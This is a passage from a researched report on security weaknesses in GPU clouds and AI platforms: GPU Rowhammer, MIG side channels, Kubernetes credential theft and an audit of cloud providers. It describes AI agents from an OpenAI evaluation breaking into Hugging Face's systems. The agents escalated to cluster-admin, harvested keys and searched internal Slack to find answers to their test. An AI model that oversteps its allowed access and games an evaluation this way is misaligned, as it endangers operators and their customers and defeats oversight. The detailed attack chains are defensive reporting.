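The Toronto group told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and published a security notice that July with its advice on ECC. When the group reported GPUBreach in November, NVIDIA said it might update the notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

The group reported GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and AWS. According to CyberInsider, the researchers kept it secret until NVIDIA published updated guidance. NVIDIA issued the guidance on August 21, and the researchers planned to release their code on November 15.

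NVIDIA could make these attacks harder by changing the driver. If the driver always kept page tables well away from programs' data, an attacker would have great difficulty flipping bits in the tables. If it checked every value from the GPU, an attacker who controlled the GPU could no longer use false messages to take over the host. Neither change would protect a model's weights from GPUHammer.

Operators can watch the GPU's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may mean someone is hammering the memory. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an attacker can also use it to find weak cells.

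A full fix needs new hardware. Memory chips could count how often each row is opened and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, or GPUs could use stronger error-correcting codes that handle several flipped bits in one word. These codes would use more memory and might slow the GPU further.

### Workstation cards and data-centre GPUs

All the flips in these studies came from Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory. Most were workstation cards, though the RTX 3060 is a desktop card. Cloud providers rent out the workstation cards, but the largest AI models generally run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which instead use HBM, a type of memory made of stacked chips.

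As of September 2026, researchers had not shown a Rowhammer flip on a GPU with HBM. GPUThor found no flips on an A30, which has an early version called HBM2. It also found none on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR memory, or on several newer workstation and gaming cards. The tests covered only 1 GB of memory on each card and used an attack designed for the older Ampere cards. Newer memory may have a better built-in defence or need a different attack.

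HBM may not be immune. Its cells work on the same principle, and Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 openings, somewhat more than the 12,000 to 16,000 that GPUThor needed on the workstation cards. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA has said in a notice that Rowhammer may affect several generations of its GPUs, including Hopper, the generation of the H100.

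Data-centre GPUs have some extra protection. From the A100 onwards, an uncorrectable error usually stops only the program that ran into it, so other tenants can keep working. HBM3, the version in many newer GPUs, also has error correction inside the memory chips. But GPUThor predicts that three flips in one word would get past the ECC on these GPUs too, if an attacker can cause them.

The A6000 shows why a low count of bit flips is weak evidence that memory is resistant. In 2025, the best known attack produced two flips per bank on that card, and Hu and colleagues note that this led people to conclude GDDR memory was highly resistant. A year later, GPUThor produced more than 14,000 per bank on the same model.

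## How data leaks between users of one GPU

An attacker can learn about another tenant's work without gaining root, and without altering the tenant's memory as the Rowhammer attacks did. She only needs to run ordinary programs on the same GPU. Data can then reach her in three ways:

- Leftover data: the GPU may not clear its memory when one user's program ends, so the next user's program can read what remains.
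- A side channel: the attacker infers what a tenant is doing from its effect on something they share. If her own program slows down slightly each time a neighbour's model produces a word, she can count the words.
- A covert channel: two programs cooperate. One has access to secret data but no permitted way to send it out, so it slows the other down in a pattern that spells out the data.

A covert channel is useful only to an attacker who already has a program on the victim's side, perhaps hidden in a library the victim installed.

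### LeftoverLocals

A GPU runs a model as a long series of short routines, many of which multiply matrices. Each group of processors has a small, fast store called local memory, where a routine keeps numbers it uses repeatedly. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes GPUs that didn't clear this store between routines, even when the next routine belonged to another user.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the security company's researchers could read about 5.5 MB at a time, or about 181 MB for each query to a model with 7 billion parameters running in llama.cpp. This was enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answers. The researchers assumed the victim was using a published model, which an attacker could identify from the leaked weights and then download. The attacker then only had to capture the input to the model's last layer, about 4 KB of numbers, and run it through their own copy of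 that layer to get the next word. The stolen text had some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow.

The demonstration was slightly easier than a real attack because the researchers had replaced one of llama.cpp's multiplication routines with a more typical one that kept the whole input in local memory. They say a more complex method would work without this change.

| GPU maker | Status |
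|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Arm | Both confirmed that their GPUs were not affected |
| Intel | No leak in the researchers' tests |
| Apple | Fixed in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix released in December 2023 |
| AMD | Optional protection from May 2024 |

NVIDIA's GPUs may have been unaffected because researchers had found similar leaks in them years earlier. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears data between them. The mode is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow down shared GPUs but doesn't say by how much. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* also describes an optional mode, which protects data left in registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working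 on.

Clearing local memory only helps if no other routine can run first. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared it, but with a separate routine, so an attacker's routine could run between the victim's routine and the clearing one.

Trail of Bits thought large clouds such as AWS and Azure were probably not exposed, because they rarely let customers share a GPU without partitioning it. It couldn't confirm this from public information, but it found that the leak worked between containers on shared Linux servers.

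### What MIG separates and what it leaves shared

Researchers have concentrated on MIG because it is NVIDIA's strongest way of dividing a GPU. The looser methods leak more easily. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a side channel in time-slicing itself. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use one GPU at once. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) reports that these programs still share caches, memory bandwidth and video engines, and that one program can see how busy another keeps the video engines.

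Each MIG partition has its own processors, memory and video engines. But Miao and colleagues found that the partitions share the PCIe link between the GPU and the host, so heavy transfers by one tenant slow down another's. Other researchers have found leaks inside the GPU.

#### The address-translation cache

Looking up the page tables for every memory access would be slow, so a GPU keeps recent address translations in a series of small caches. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) showed that all MIG partitions on the A30 and A100 share the last of these caches, although NVIDIA had said each partition had its own path through the entire memory system.

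A program can fill part of this cache to push out another program's translations. The other program's next memory access then takes more than 1,250 clock cycles instead of fewer than 850. The researchers built a covert channel from this difference, using one half of the cache to signal 0 and the other half to signal 1.

In the laboratory, the channel carried 31 kilobits per second with about 0.2% errors. The researchers then tried it on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, where they got three of their own accounts onto one A100. A neighbour training an image-recognition model did not affect the channel. With a model also training in the sender's own partition, the channel still carried 25.4 kilobits per second with more than 99.5% accuracy. Ordinary programs cause little interference because the earlier caches hold nearly all the translations they need.

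The channel is a serious threat to passwords and keys but a slow way to steal a model. At 25 kilobits per second, it can send a 256-bit encryption key in about a hundredth of a second. Sending the weights of a model with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about a week.

Zhang and colleagues also used a side channel to identify which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using. They did this with 100% accuracy from the first 30 seconds of a training run, but they call the result preliminary. NVIDIA has since said that it mitigated the leak in Hopper, its next GPU generation, which includes the H100.

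#### Memory barriers

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested the partitioned level-2 cache, the part of MIG that had looked most secure. They confirmed that a program in one partition cannot push another tenant's data out of the cache. But they found a leak through memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. A barrier in one partition slightly slows some memory reads in all the others.

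On the H100 and H200, starting any routine on the GPU seems to trigger barriers. The slowdown is only about 0.7%, but an attacker can detect it by timing thousands of reads at once. This shows her the rhythm in which a neighbour starts routines. Language models start many of them; GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, started about 19,000 to produce one answer.

This rhythm differs between models. A classifier trained on recordings of 20 models identified the right one about 94% of the time. The rhythm also changes when a model finishes processing the prompt and starts generating its answer, which let the researchers time the two stages separately. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), they inferred the exact length 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to infer, and very hard for models that process the prompt almost instantly, such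 as Llama 3.2 1B.

Used as a covert channel, the barriers carried at most 1.57 kilobits per second. Unlike the PCIe link, they also reveal the activity of a model that fits entirely in GPU memory. The attack on language models doesn't work on the A30 or A100, because those GPUs trigger no barriers when a routine starts. The H100 reportedly closed a different leak found in the A100 but introduced the one this attack uses.

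#### PAGE404

*PAGE404*, from October 2026, concerns the GH200, an NVIDIA module that links a processor and a Hopper GPU so that the GPU can work directly with data in the host's memory. Counters on the GPU count its reads of each region of that memory. After 256 reads of a region, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

All MIG partitions share the same 256 counters. A tenant who reads enough different regions takes over counters that a neighbour was using, so the neighbour's data doesn't move when it should. This produced a covert channel of about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with about 5%. To use the counters as a side channel, the researchers had to modify their test programs to keep data in the host's memory.

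The second leak is in the driver, which moves data for every tenant and takes longer when one of them keeps it busy. It worked as a covert channel in only about half of the runs, but it was the better side channel. By timing the delays, the researchers identified with up to 94% accuracy which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. They also recognised programs that ran only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy. The paper attributes the delays to a lock on a program's memory records, but it describes the lock as belonging to a single program, so it is less clear how one tenant's program delays another's.

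The researchers also estimated how many tokens the model Gemma 3 1B had processed, and were off by 4.6 tokens on average. They used only 20 short prompts, and no answer exceeded 128 tokens.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and tenants who distrust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink. They are right about the shared counters and driver, but NVIDIA fairly describes the leak as coarse for the attacks demonstrated so far.

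### From the laboratory to a busy cloud

None of the MIG side channels recovered any prompt text or model weights. If the hospital clerk's model ran on a MIG partition, another user of the GPU might learn which small model it was and that it had turned a long input into a short output, which suggests a summary. She wouldn't learn the patient's name, but knowing the model could help her prepare a jailbreak for it in advance.

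A busy cloud would make even this harder. The attacker first has to get onto the same GPU as her victim. Her classifier can only recognise models she has recorded beforehand, which would exclude a company's private model. It is also less accurate on a machine other than the one it was trained on. *PAGE404* reports that accuracy fell to 72% when a classifier trained on a GH200 at the research facility CloudLab was tested on a GH200 with a different driver version at the commercial provider Lambda, though this is still far better than the 5% she would get by guessing.

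The classifier in that test relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. An inference server typically loads its model once and keeps it running for days, so the attacker would have to be watching when it loads. The estimate of prompt length also depended on seeing the victim's program shut down after answering.

Batching is a bigger obstacle. Both teams assumed that the model handled one prompt at a time, but inference servers usually group requests, so an attacker might see several answers end without knowing which prompt each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent a small MIG partition often have light workloads and do run one prompt at a time, which is plausible for a personal assistant but less so for a popular service.

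Other tenants also add noise. With one or two extra programs on the GPU, the capacity of the barrier channel fell from 1.57 kilobits per second to between 0.77 and 1.30. The team didn't report how much the noise reduced their accuracy in identifying models.

Data can also leak between virtual machines that share a GPU. Jin, Guo and Zhang used the address-translation caches to spy on other virtual machines through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. They revealed hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2 and identified the web pages people visited on virtual desktops. *PAGE404* also cites MIGraine, an attack that works between MIG partitions even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

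Data can also leak through the connections between GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) found that NVIDIA lets ordinary users read performance counters for NVLink traffic, and that these counters reveal information about other users' applications.

### Countermeasures and their cost

| Leak | Proposed countermeasure | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover local memory | Clear it before another routine can start | None given |
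| Address-translation cache | Monitor it from a spare MIG partition and flood it with noise if someone seems to be signalling | No slowdown for other tenants, but it occupies a partition and uses more power |
| Memory barriers | Issue random barriers from a second partition, or combine a model's routines into fewer, longer ones | None given |
| Counters and driver on the GH200 | Give each partition its own counters and its own share of the driver's work | None given |

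Zhang and colleagues built their defence and tested it against the covert channel only. A neighbour's training run took about 79 minutes with or without the defence, but on a GPU with seven partitions the provider would lose roughly a seventh of the capacity it could rent out.

The defences against barriers are harder to use. A customer who can't afford a second partition could add barriers to her own program, but they would slow its memory operations considerably. She could also combine routines, but that takes a lot of engineering, especially when a model depends on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

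NVIDIA's virtual GPU software would give each tenant of a GH200 a separate driver, but it doesn't support the module's Arm processor. Even if it did, the delays might reappear in the manager that serves all the virtual GPUs. Only NVIDIA can divide the counters in future chips, and it has said it doesn't see a security issue to fix.

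## From one machine to the whole platform through stolen credentials

Most of the attacks described so far give an attacker control of one machine, or some information about what another user is doing on it. To go further, the attacker usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to another system. AI platforms hold many credentials because programs have to fetch models, read datasets and save results when nobody is there to log in. An attacker with a stolen credential can do anything its owner could. Using it requires no software flaw, so installing updates doesn't help.

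### What a worker holds

A worker is a program that takes jobs from a queue, such as converting the datasets people upload. An attacker who can run code in its container will usually find several kinds of credential:

- Environment variables often contain database passwords and cloud keys. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells access-management software, points out that they never expire and leave no record of who has read them.
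- Kubernetes puts a token in every pod by default. The token belongs to a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person.
- Registry passwords let a node download private container images. If a password also permits uploads, an attacker can replace an image that other machines will later run.
- A cloud machine can get temporary credentials from a metadata service, at an address that works only from the machine itself. This saves engineers from storing a key there. But unless the operator prevents it, a container can use the address too, and the credentials it gets are the whole machine's.

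Other credentials are exposed in public datasets. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 credentials that still worked, including administrator keys for cloud accounts. One of them gave access to 393 GB of personal data.

### How one permission becomes control of a cluster

A service account's roles determine what an attacker can do with it. A Kubernetes role lists permitted actions, such as reading or creating, and the kinds of object they apply to. It can cover one namespace or the whole cluster. Some permissions that seem limited give an attacker nearly full control when they cover the whole cluster.

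Creating pods is one of them, because whoever creates a pod also chooses its settings. She can request a privileged pod, which has few of the usual restrictions, and mount the host's entire file system inside it. That gives her root on the node without exploiting any flaw in the kernel, the driver or NVIDIA's toolkit. Administrators can prevent this with an admission policy, a set of rules that the control plane applies to each request before accepting it, but they have to set one up.

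Permission to read secrets is just as dangerous, because Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. An account that can read all of them can use every credential they contain. An account that can issue tokens for other service accounts can act as any of those accounts.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, intruders in Hugging Face's systems went from access to a single dataset worker to administrator rights on two clusters in about twelve and a half hours. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face published a short account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16 and a much fuller one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

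Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the actions the agents took from July 9 to July 13. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside the company's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 7,677 actions on Saturday, July 11, when nearly all of the steps below took place.

| July 11 (UTC) | What the agents did | What could have prevented it |
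|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the service-account token in a dataset worker's pod | Safe handling of dataset configurations |
| Later that day | Got the node's credentials, then tokens for a storage driver | Blocking containers from the metadata service |
| 19:53 | Created a privileged pod and became root on the node | A narrower role for the driver, or an admission policy |
| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database | A password that expired |
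| 20:23 to 21:32 | Read the cluster's secrets, including one with 136 keys | Keeping the most powerful keys elsewhere |
| 21:23 | Joined the company's private network | A short-lived key with less access |
| 22:43 | Became administrator of two clusters within one second | A separate credential for each cluster |

#### From the dataset worker to the node

The worker converted datasets that anyone could upload, following a configuration file that came with each one. One flaw in how it handled the configuration files let them specify a file on the worker itself as the data, so the worker returned its own environment variables, including cloud keys and a database password, as if they were part of the dataset. The other flaw let the agents run code.

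Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code. The security company Elastic notes that the later report made clear the first flaw only exposed files. A defender watching only for unexpected programs could have missed it, even though it exposed working credentials.

The agents first tried to make the worker fetch credentials from the metadata service, but Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses blocked the request. The list didn't cover local files, so the agents switched to those.

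Once the agents could run code in the pod, they could contact the metadata service themselves instead of having the worker do it. They got the node's credentials, which let them impersonate the node to the control plane. A node has to request tokens for the pods it runs, and the agents used this ability to get tokens for a storage driver, the software that connects disks to containers. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) stresses that the control plane issued these tokens through a documented function and that the agents didn't steal them. The tokens were valid for 24 hours.

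A recent version of Kubernetes limits which services a node can request tokens for. According to trackr.live, this would probably not have helped, because almost every pod already has a token for the control plane, the service the agents were trying to use.

The storage driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster, and Hugging Face had no admission policy blocking privileged ones. The agents created a privileged pod, became root on its node, and spread to eleven nodes with pods that came back after deletion.

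Wiz had shown Hugging Face the first part of this route in April 2024. Its researchers uploaded a model with a program hidden inside and, once the program was running, used the metadata service to act as the node. They recommended stopping pods from reaching that service. Hugging Face blocked access to it for all workloads only after the 2026 intrusion, so any earlier fix evidently hadn't covered the dataset workers.

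#### One secret with 136 keys

The agents used root access and the driver's tokens to read the cluster's secrets. One object held 136 keys, and Hugging Face, as quoted by Delinea, traced everything that followed to that object.

Hugging Face used Amazon's managed Kubernetes, which encrypts stored secrets by default, but this didn't stop the agents. The encryption only protects against someone who steals the disk. The control plane decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, and the agents had that permission.

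One of the 136 keys let new devices join Hugging Face's private network, which ran on software from Tailscale. Hugging Face had meant the key for the automated systems that build and test its software, so devices that joined with it could reach those systems' internal networks. The agents used the key to enrol devices 181 times during the campaign. In its reply, Tailscale said that safer defaults and workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With workload identity federation, a machine proves its identity through its cloud provider each time it connects, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

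Another key belonged to an internal service that connected Hugging Face's tools to its clusters. The company had given this service the same credential on many clusters and put it in Kubernetes' group of unrestricted administrators. In the company's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere." The service also supplied the address of every connected cluster. The agents then reached most of the clusters that accepted the credential.

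Sharing this credential did more damage than any other mistake in the intrusion. Without it, the agents would still have controlled one cluster, but they would have needed another way into each of the others. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24218*, an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, reports a similar mistake by NVIDIA at the factory. NVIDIA copied one system image onto many of its DGX machines, including the keys that prove each machine's identity to people logging in. Anyone who extracted the key from one machine could impersonate the others.

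The agents also found a signing key that Hugging Face used to issue identity tokens. A stolen token expires, but with the key the agents could make new tokens whenever they wanted, and no log of issued tokens would list them. Hugging Face saw the agents use these forged tokens only to read their own private datasets.

Replacing a signing key doesn't always take effect immediately, because services that check signatures often keep a copy of the list of trusted keys and may accept the old key for hours. trackr.live recommends keeping the key in a separate signing service that never reveals it. That service also has to check who each token is for and how long it lasts, because otherwise a compromised program could get it to sign any token.

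#### What the agents reached

The agents took little, given how much access they had. The only customer content they read was five datasets related to the security tests they were trying to pass. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which reproduces the report's summary, adds that the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. They read the internal database but changed nothing in it, and network records show no bulk copying. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or published software.

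The agents also had permission to change some of the company's internal source code. They proposed a change to test the system that builds the company's software. A rule about what that system could run was one of the few controls inside the platform that worked. It prevented the agents from altering the build scripts, and none of their changes were released.

Much of the restraint, though, came from the agents' goal, which was to find the answers to a test. According to Delinea, they sent every destructive cloud command in a trial mode that changes nothing. An attacker who wanted to steal customers' private models or commit sabotage would have had reason to do more with the same access.

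Hugging Face's account of customer content also leaves out some of what the agents saw inside the company. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public evidence, shows that the agents searched the company's Slack messages for information about their evaluation.

#### Alerts and repairs

Hugging Face's security software detected the activity and connected several of the signals, but it didn't raise the alert's priority or call the engineer on duty. The agents kept going until the security team cut their network access on Monday, July 13.

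Attacks like this are hard to spot because a legitimate program might make any of the same requests. Nodes request tokens all day, so an alert on every request would be useless. trackr.live suggests checking whether the node requesting a token is running a pod that needs it. This check requires the control plane's audit log, which Amazon's managed Kubernetes leaves off by default and charges for.

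After the intrusion, Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the dataset worker, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the stolen credentials, including the signing key. It also tightened the admission rules on its clusters, and severe alerts now reach an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

Delinea considers blocking access to the metadata service the most valuable single fix, because it requires only a settings change and would have cut off the agents' route to the node's identity. The attack might still have continued, because the agents already had cloud keys and a database password from the worker's environment variables, and they had time to try other routes.

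Delinea argues more broadly that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control. Delinea sells access management, so it has an interest in that reading, but the timeline supports it. After exploiting the two flaws in the dataset worker, the agents relied almost entirely on credentials and permissions that Hugging Face's systems accepted.

### Managed platforms that give jobs too much access

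The agents at Hugging Face had to gain a powerful identity in stages, but on some managed AI platforms a customer's job starts with one. The service needs an identity that can read training data and save the finished model, and the provider can't know in advance where each customer keeps these things. Providers therefore tend to grant broad permissions by default, so that the service works for every customer from the first day.

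In *ModeLeak* (2024), researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described two attacks on Google's Vertex AI. Someone allowed to create a custom training job could run code under Google's service identity, which had access to far more of the project's data than that person did. A malicious model, once a company deployed it, could also copy the other models the company had fine-tuned in the same project. Google fixed both problems.

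In January 2026, the security company XM Cyber reported that a user with read-only access to a Ray cluster on Vertex AI could also open a root session on the cluster's main machine and take the service identity's credentials. Google replied that the system was working as intended.

Amazon's SageMaker had a similar problem with a default role. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) found that this role could read and write all of a customer's cloud storage, including folders where other Amazon services kept scripts they would later run. A malicious model loaded in SageMaker could have changed those scripts and taken over the other services. Amazon reduced the access its default roles receive.

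Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning stored scripts for running jobs in the customer's storage account, and Orca Security reported in 2025 that anyone who could write to that account could alter them. An altered script ran with the permissions of the machine that executed it, which in some default configurations were those of the user who had created the machine. Microsoft said this was by design, because it treats access to the storage as equivalent to access to the machine, but it clarified its documentation and changed the platform to run jobs from a saved copy of the code.

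Google's and Microsoft's replies are defensible descriptions of how their products work. But an administrator who gives a colleague a role called "viewer", or permission to write to a storage folder, is unlikely to think she is handing over control of a machine. As with Ray's missing login, customers have no update to install. They have to replace the default identity with one that can reach only what the job needs, then fix whatever stops working.

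In all of these cases, the attacker needed some access to the victim's account or had to get the victim to load the attacker's model. Wiz crossed the more serious boundary between customers in *SAPwned* (2024), its study of SAP AI Core, a platform for training and running models on business data. The researchers started an ordinary training job, got around the restrictions on its network traffic, and found internal services that accepted requests from anyone who could connect. They used one of these to become administrators of the cluster. They could then have read other customers' models and training data, and the credentials those customers had given SAP for their own cloud accounts. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published.

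### NVIDIA Brev and the keys that providers keep

Customers give credentials to a provider so that its software can set up machines and connect services. A breach at the provider can then expose systems that the provider doesn't run.

NVIDIA Brev is a platform that sets up GPU machines for developers. NVIDIA told customers that it had found unauthorised activity there between October 4 and October 20, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, the information at risk included SSH keys that Brev had created for logging in to customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the old ones. HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) adds that NVIDIA closed the flaw but didn't disclose how the attackers got in or how far the breach extended.

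NVIDIA's statement is only partly reassuring, because a login with a stolen key looks like a normal login. During those sixteen days, an intruder could have copied data or added her own key, which would still work after Brev's key was replaced. A cautious customer would check her machine's login records for that period or rebuild the machine.

Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, lists six other providers that reported leaked credentials between October 14 and October 21. One of them, the application host Railway, said an intruder might have read customers' environment variables, in some cases after decryption, and told every customer to replace them. Railway believes the attack is one of a series aimed at obtaining keys for AI providers' services. The database service TiDB Cloud reported that someone with a stolen service-account credential had copied internal data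 for four weeks, including customers' encrypted API keys.

The worst of these breaches was at Zeabur, a smaller hosting platform, where an attacker read about 3.2 million environment-variable records from 321,810 accounts. The attacker got in with Zeabur's leaked administrator tokens, which had no expiry date and which nobody had changed since January 2024. Zeabur had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August, but it missed these tokens.

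## What an audit of GPU clouds found in 2026

In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe weaknesses that they and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis found by testing GPU clouds, rather than through breaches like those at Hugging Face and Zeabur. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres and publishes ClusterMAX, a rating of GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. At one provider, the testers ran code as a different tenant.

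### How SemiAnalysis tested the providers

The testers acted as customers. A provider gave them a cluster, and they looked for anything belonging to someone else that they could reach from it. They had begun by checking whether the software was up to date, and the work grew into full security audits, which they did for free. They also interviewed providers and customers about parts of the system that a tenant can't see.

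With help from AI models, the auditors relied on wrong settings and publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. The article reports no new vulnerabilities, so an attacker who rented the same machines could have found the same problems.

SemiAnalysis told each provider what it had found and how to fix it, and allowed 90 days before publication. Every provider met the deadline. The testers checked some repairs themselves and accepted the provider's written confirmation for others. If a provider ignored them or argued, the testers told its customers, prospective customers and investors.

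The audit is good evidence that these failures exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Despite the "most" in its title, the article doesn't report how many of the 25 providers failed each test. It also doesn't name most of those that failed, so a customer can't find out whether her provider was among them. SemiAnalysis tested only companies that had given it a cluster, so the 25 were not a random sample of the 323 it tracks. This could make the results look better or worse than is typical. A provider that knows it is being rated has reason to hand over its best cluster, but one provider blamed a missing setting on the rush to prepare the machines for the testers.

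SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the ratings. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rated 77 providers in September 2026, and the firm sells a dashboard and other research alongside the ratings. Providers use the ratings to advertise. CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, promoted its top "Platinum" rating in a press release on Business Wire. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) stated that the ratings are not connected to what clients pay the firm.

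### One cluster for several tenants

The most serious failure was at a provider that ran several tenants on one Kubernetes cluster. It used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like their own cluster, with a separate control plane, so they can install extensions or create namespaces without affecting anyone else. But the provider had chosen vCluster's "shared nodes" setup, in which all the tenants' containers run on the same pool of machines. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) explains that this setup separates the tenants' control planes but not their programs or network traffic.

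From their own tenant, the testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces, the labels on the nodes and the hardware of the hosts. This told them who else was there, but it didn't get them in. The provider had made other mistakes that did:

- All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including NVIDIA's GPU Operator.
- The network rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants by default weren't working properly.
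- The kubelet on every node, which can run commands inside that node's containers, had a public internet address.

Together these gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in that tenant's containers. They built one of the attacks in an afternoon. The provider set up a second tenant for them to attack, so the demonstration didn't affect a real customer's work.

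Any cluster can have old software or a faulty network rule, but these mistakes were so dangerous here because unrelated tenants shared the machines. If each tenant had had its own nodes on its own network, an attacker who exploited the same old software would mostly have compromised their own systems.

The repair took several months and repeated reminders. The provider upgraded vCluster and followed its recommendations, which call for "private nodes" that belong to one tenant. vCluster didn't release private nodes for general use until August 2025. If the provider's earlier version was as old as the rest of its software, it didn't include them.

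vCluster says it designed shared nodes for departments of one large company. CoreWeave also used them for its early service before building its own Kubernetes system, which took years. And private nodes are not enough by themselves, according to vCluster, because the provider still has to put each tenant's machines on a separate network.

The shared cluster also passed machines from one tenant to another without reinstalling them, because only Kubernetes's own rules determined which tenant had each machine. A password, model file or malicious program that one tenant left on a disk could still be there for the next.

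### A monitoring key that opened every tenant's records

Another provider stored measurements from all its customers' machines in Prometheus, a database for monitoring data. Customers saw their own figures on a dashboard built with Grafana, a charting program. When the testers first opened their dashboard, it showed their four machines and one that belonged to another customer.

The testers reported this and kept looking. They found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's records, then displayed only the customer's own. Anyone who sent the key directly to Prometheus could read them all. The records the testers found came from banks, telecoms companies, research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country they were working in.

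The records the testers list include how busy each GPU was, the names of projects and running programs, and readings from firewalls and switches, but not prompts or model weights. For tenants using vLLM, they also show how many requests the software received and how quickly it began to answer. Researchers studying side channels in MIG had to time thousands of memory reads to learn less than this about a neighbour. The records also revealed administration pages on other tenants' machines, which may have had a known flaw, but the testers didn't try to exploit it.

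Hiding other customers' data on the screen doesn't protect it if a customer can get the key that gives access to it. The database, or a program in front of it, has to check who is making each request, and each tenant needs a key that works only for its own records. SemiAnalysis says the provider that had exposed the intelligence agency fixed the problem within a week, and that it verified the fix.

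### InfiniBand partitions that didn't separate anyone

Servers that train a model together exchange data constantly, usually over a separate, very fast network. InfiniBand is a common type, and several tenants often share one InfiniBand network. The provider separates tenants with partition keys, which are numbers that identify the partitions a machine belongs to. Two machines can communicate only if they share a partition.

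Every machine normally starts in a default partition, so the provider has to create a partition for each tenant and also either remove the tenant's machines from the default one or restrict what they can do there. Nanos and colleagues describe two providers that had only created the tenant partitions.

At one provider, the testers could list 532 host names and endpoints, and the names identified other customers and some of the provider's internal systems. The provider had also misconfigured a second key, which protects sensitive operations on the network's central directory of devices. The testers stopped there, so they did not show that a tenant could read other customers' data.

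This finding may be older than the audit. In April 2026, marketing staff at a provider, apparently the one with the 532 endpoints, twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence it had already published about visible endpoints, because the sentence might harm the brand. They said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the date of its test to November 2025.

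At the other provider, the testers' four nodes belonged to their own partition and also to the default partition, which contained every node on the network. The testers could find 80 nodes, but their own four couldn't reach one another in a basic connection test. The provider also hadn't set the management key, which prevents unauthorised machines from changing the settings of network devices. The provider said it hadn't finished preparing the cluster, which may be true, but a paying customer in a hurry could have received it in the same state.

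The same cluster also had a simpler weakness. One of the provider's login keys gave root access to every machine in it, much like the administrator credential Hugging Face had used on many clusters.

Hedgehog blames errors like these on engineers configuring dozens of switches by hand. The company sells network automation, so it has an interest in saying this, but the explanation fits the second provider, where one faulty configuration exposed the neighbours and cut off the customer's own machines.

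Cloud companies can also make the network less dependent on the tenant's server. Oracle says that a server in its large Ethernet-based clusters can't access the fast network until it has proved its identity, and that the network then enforces the separation, which software on the tenant's machine can't change. When Oracle added InfiniBand networks, it found that they brought new security challenges. Even correct keys depend on the software that manages them, and the Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), a Canadian government notice, reports vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's program for managing InfiniBand networks.

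### The computer inside the network card

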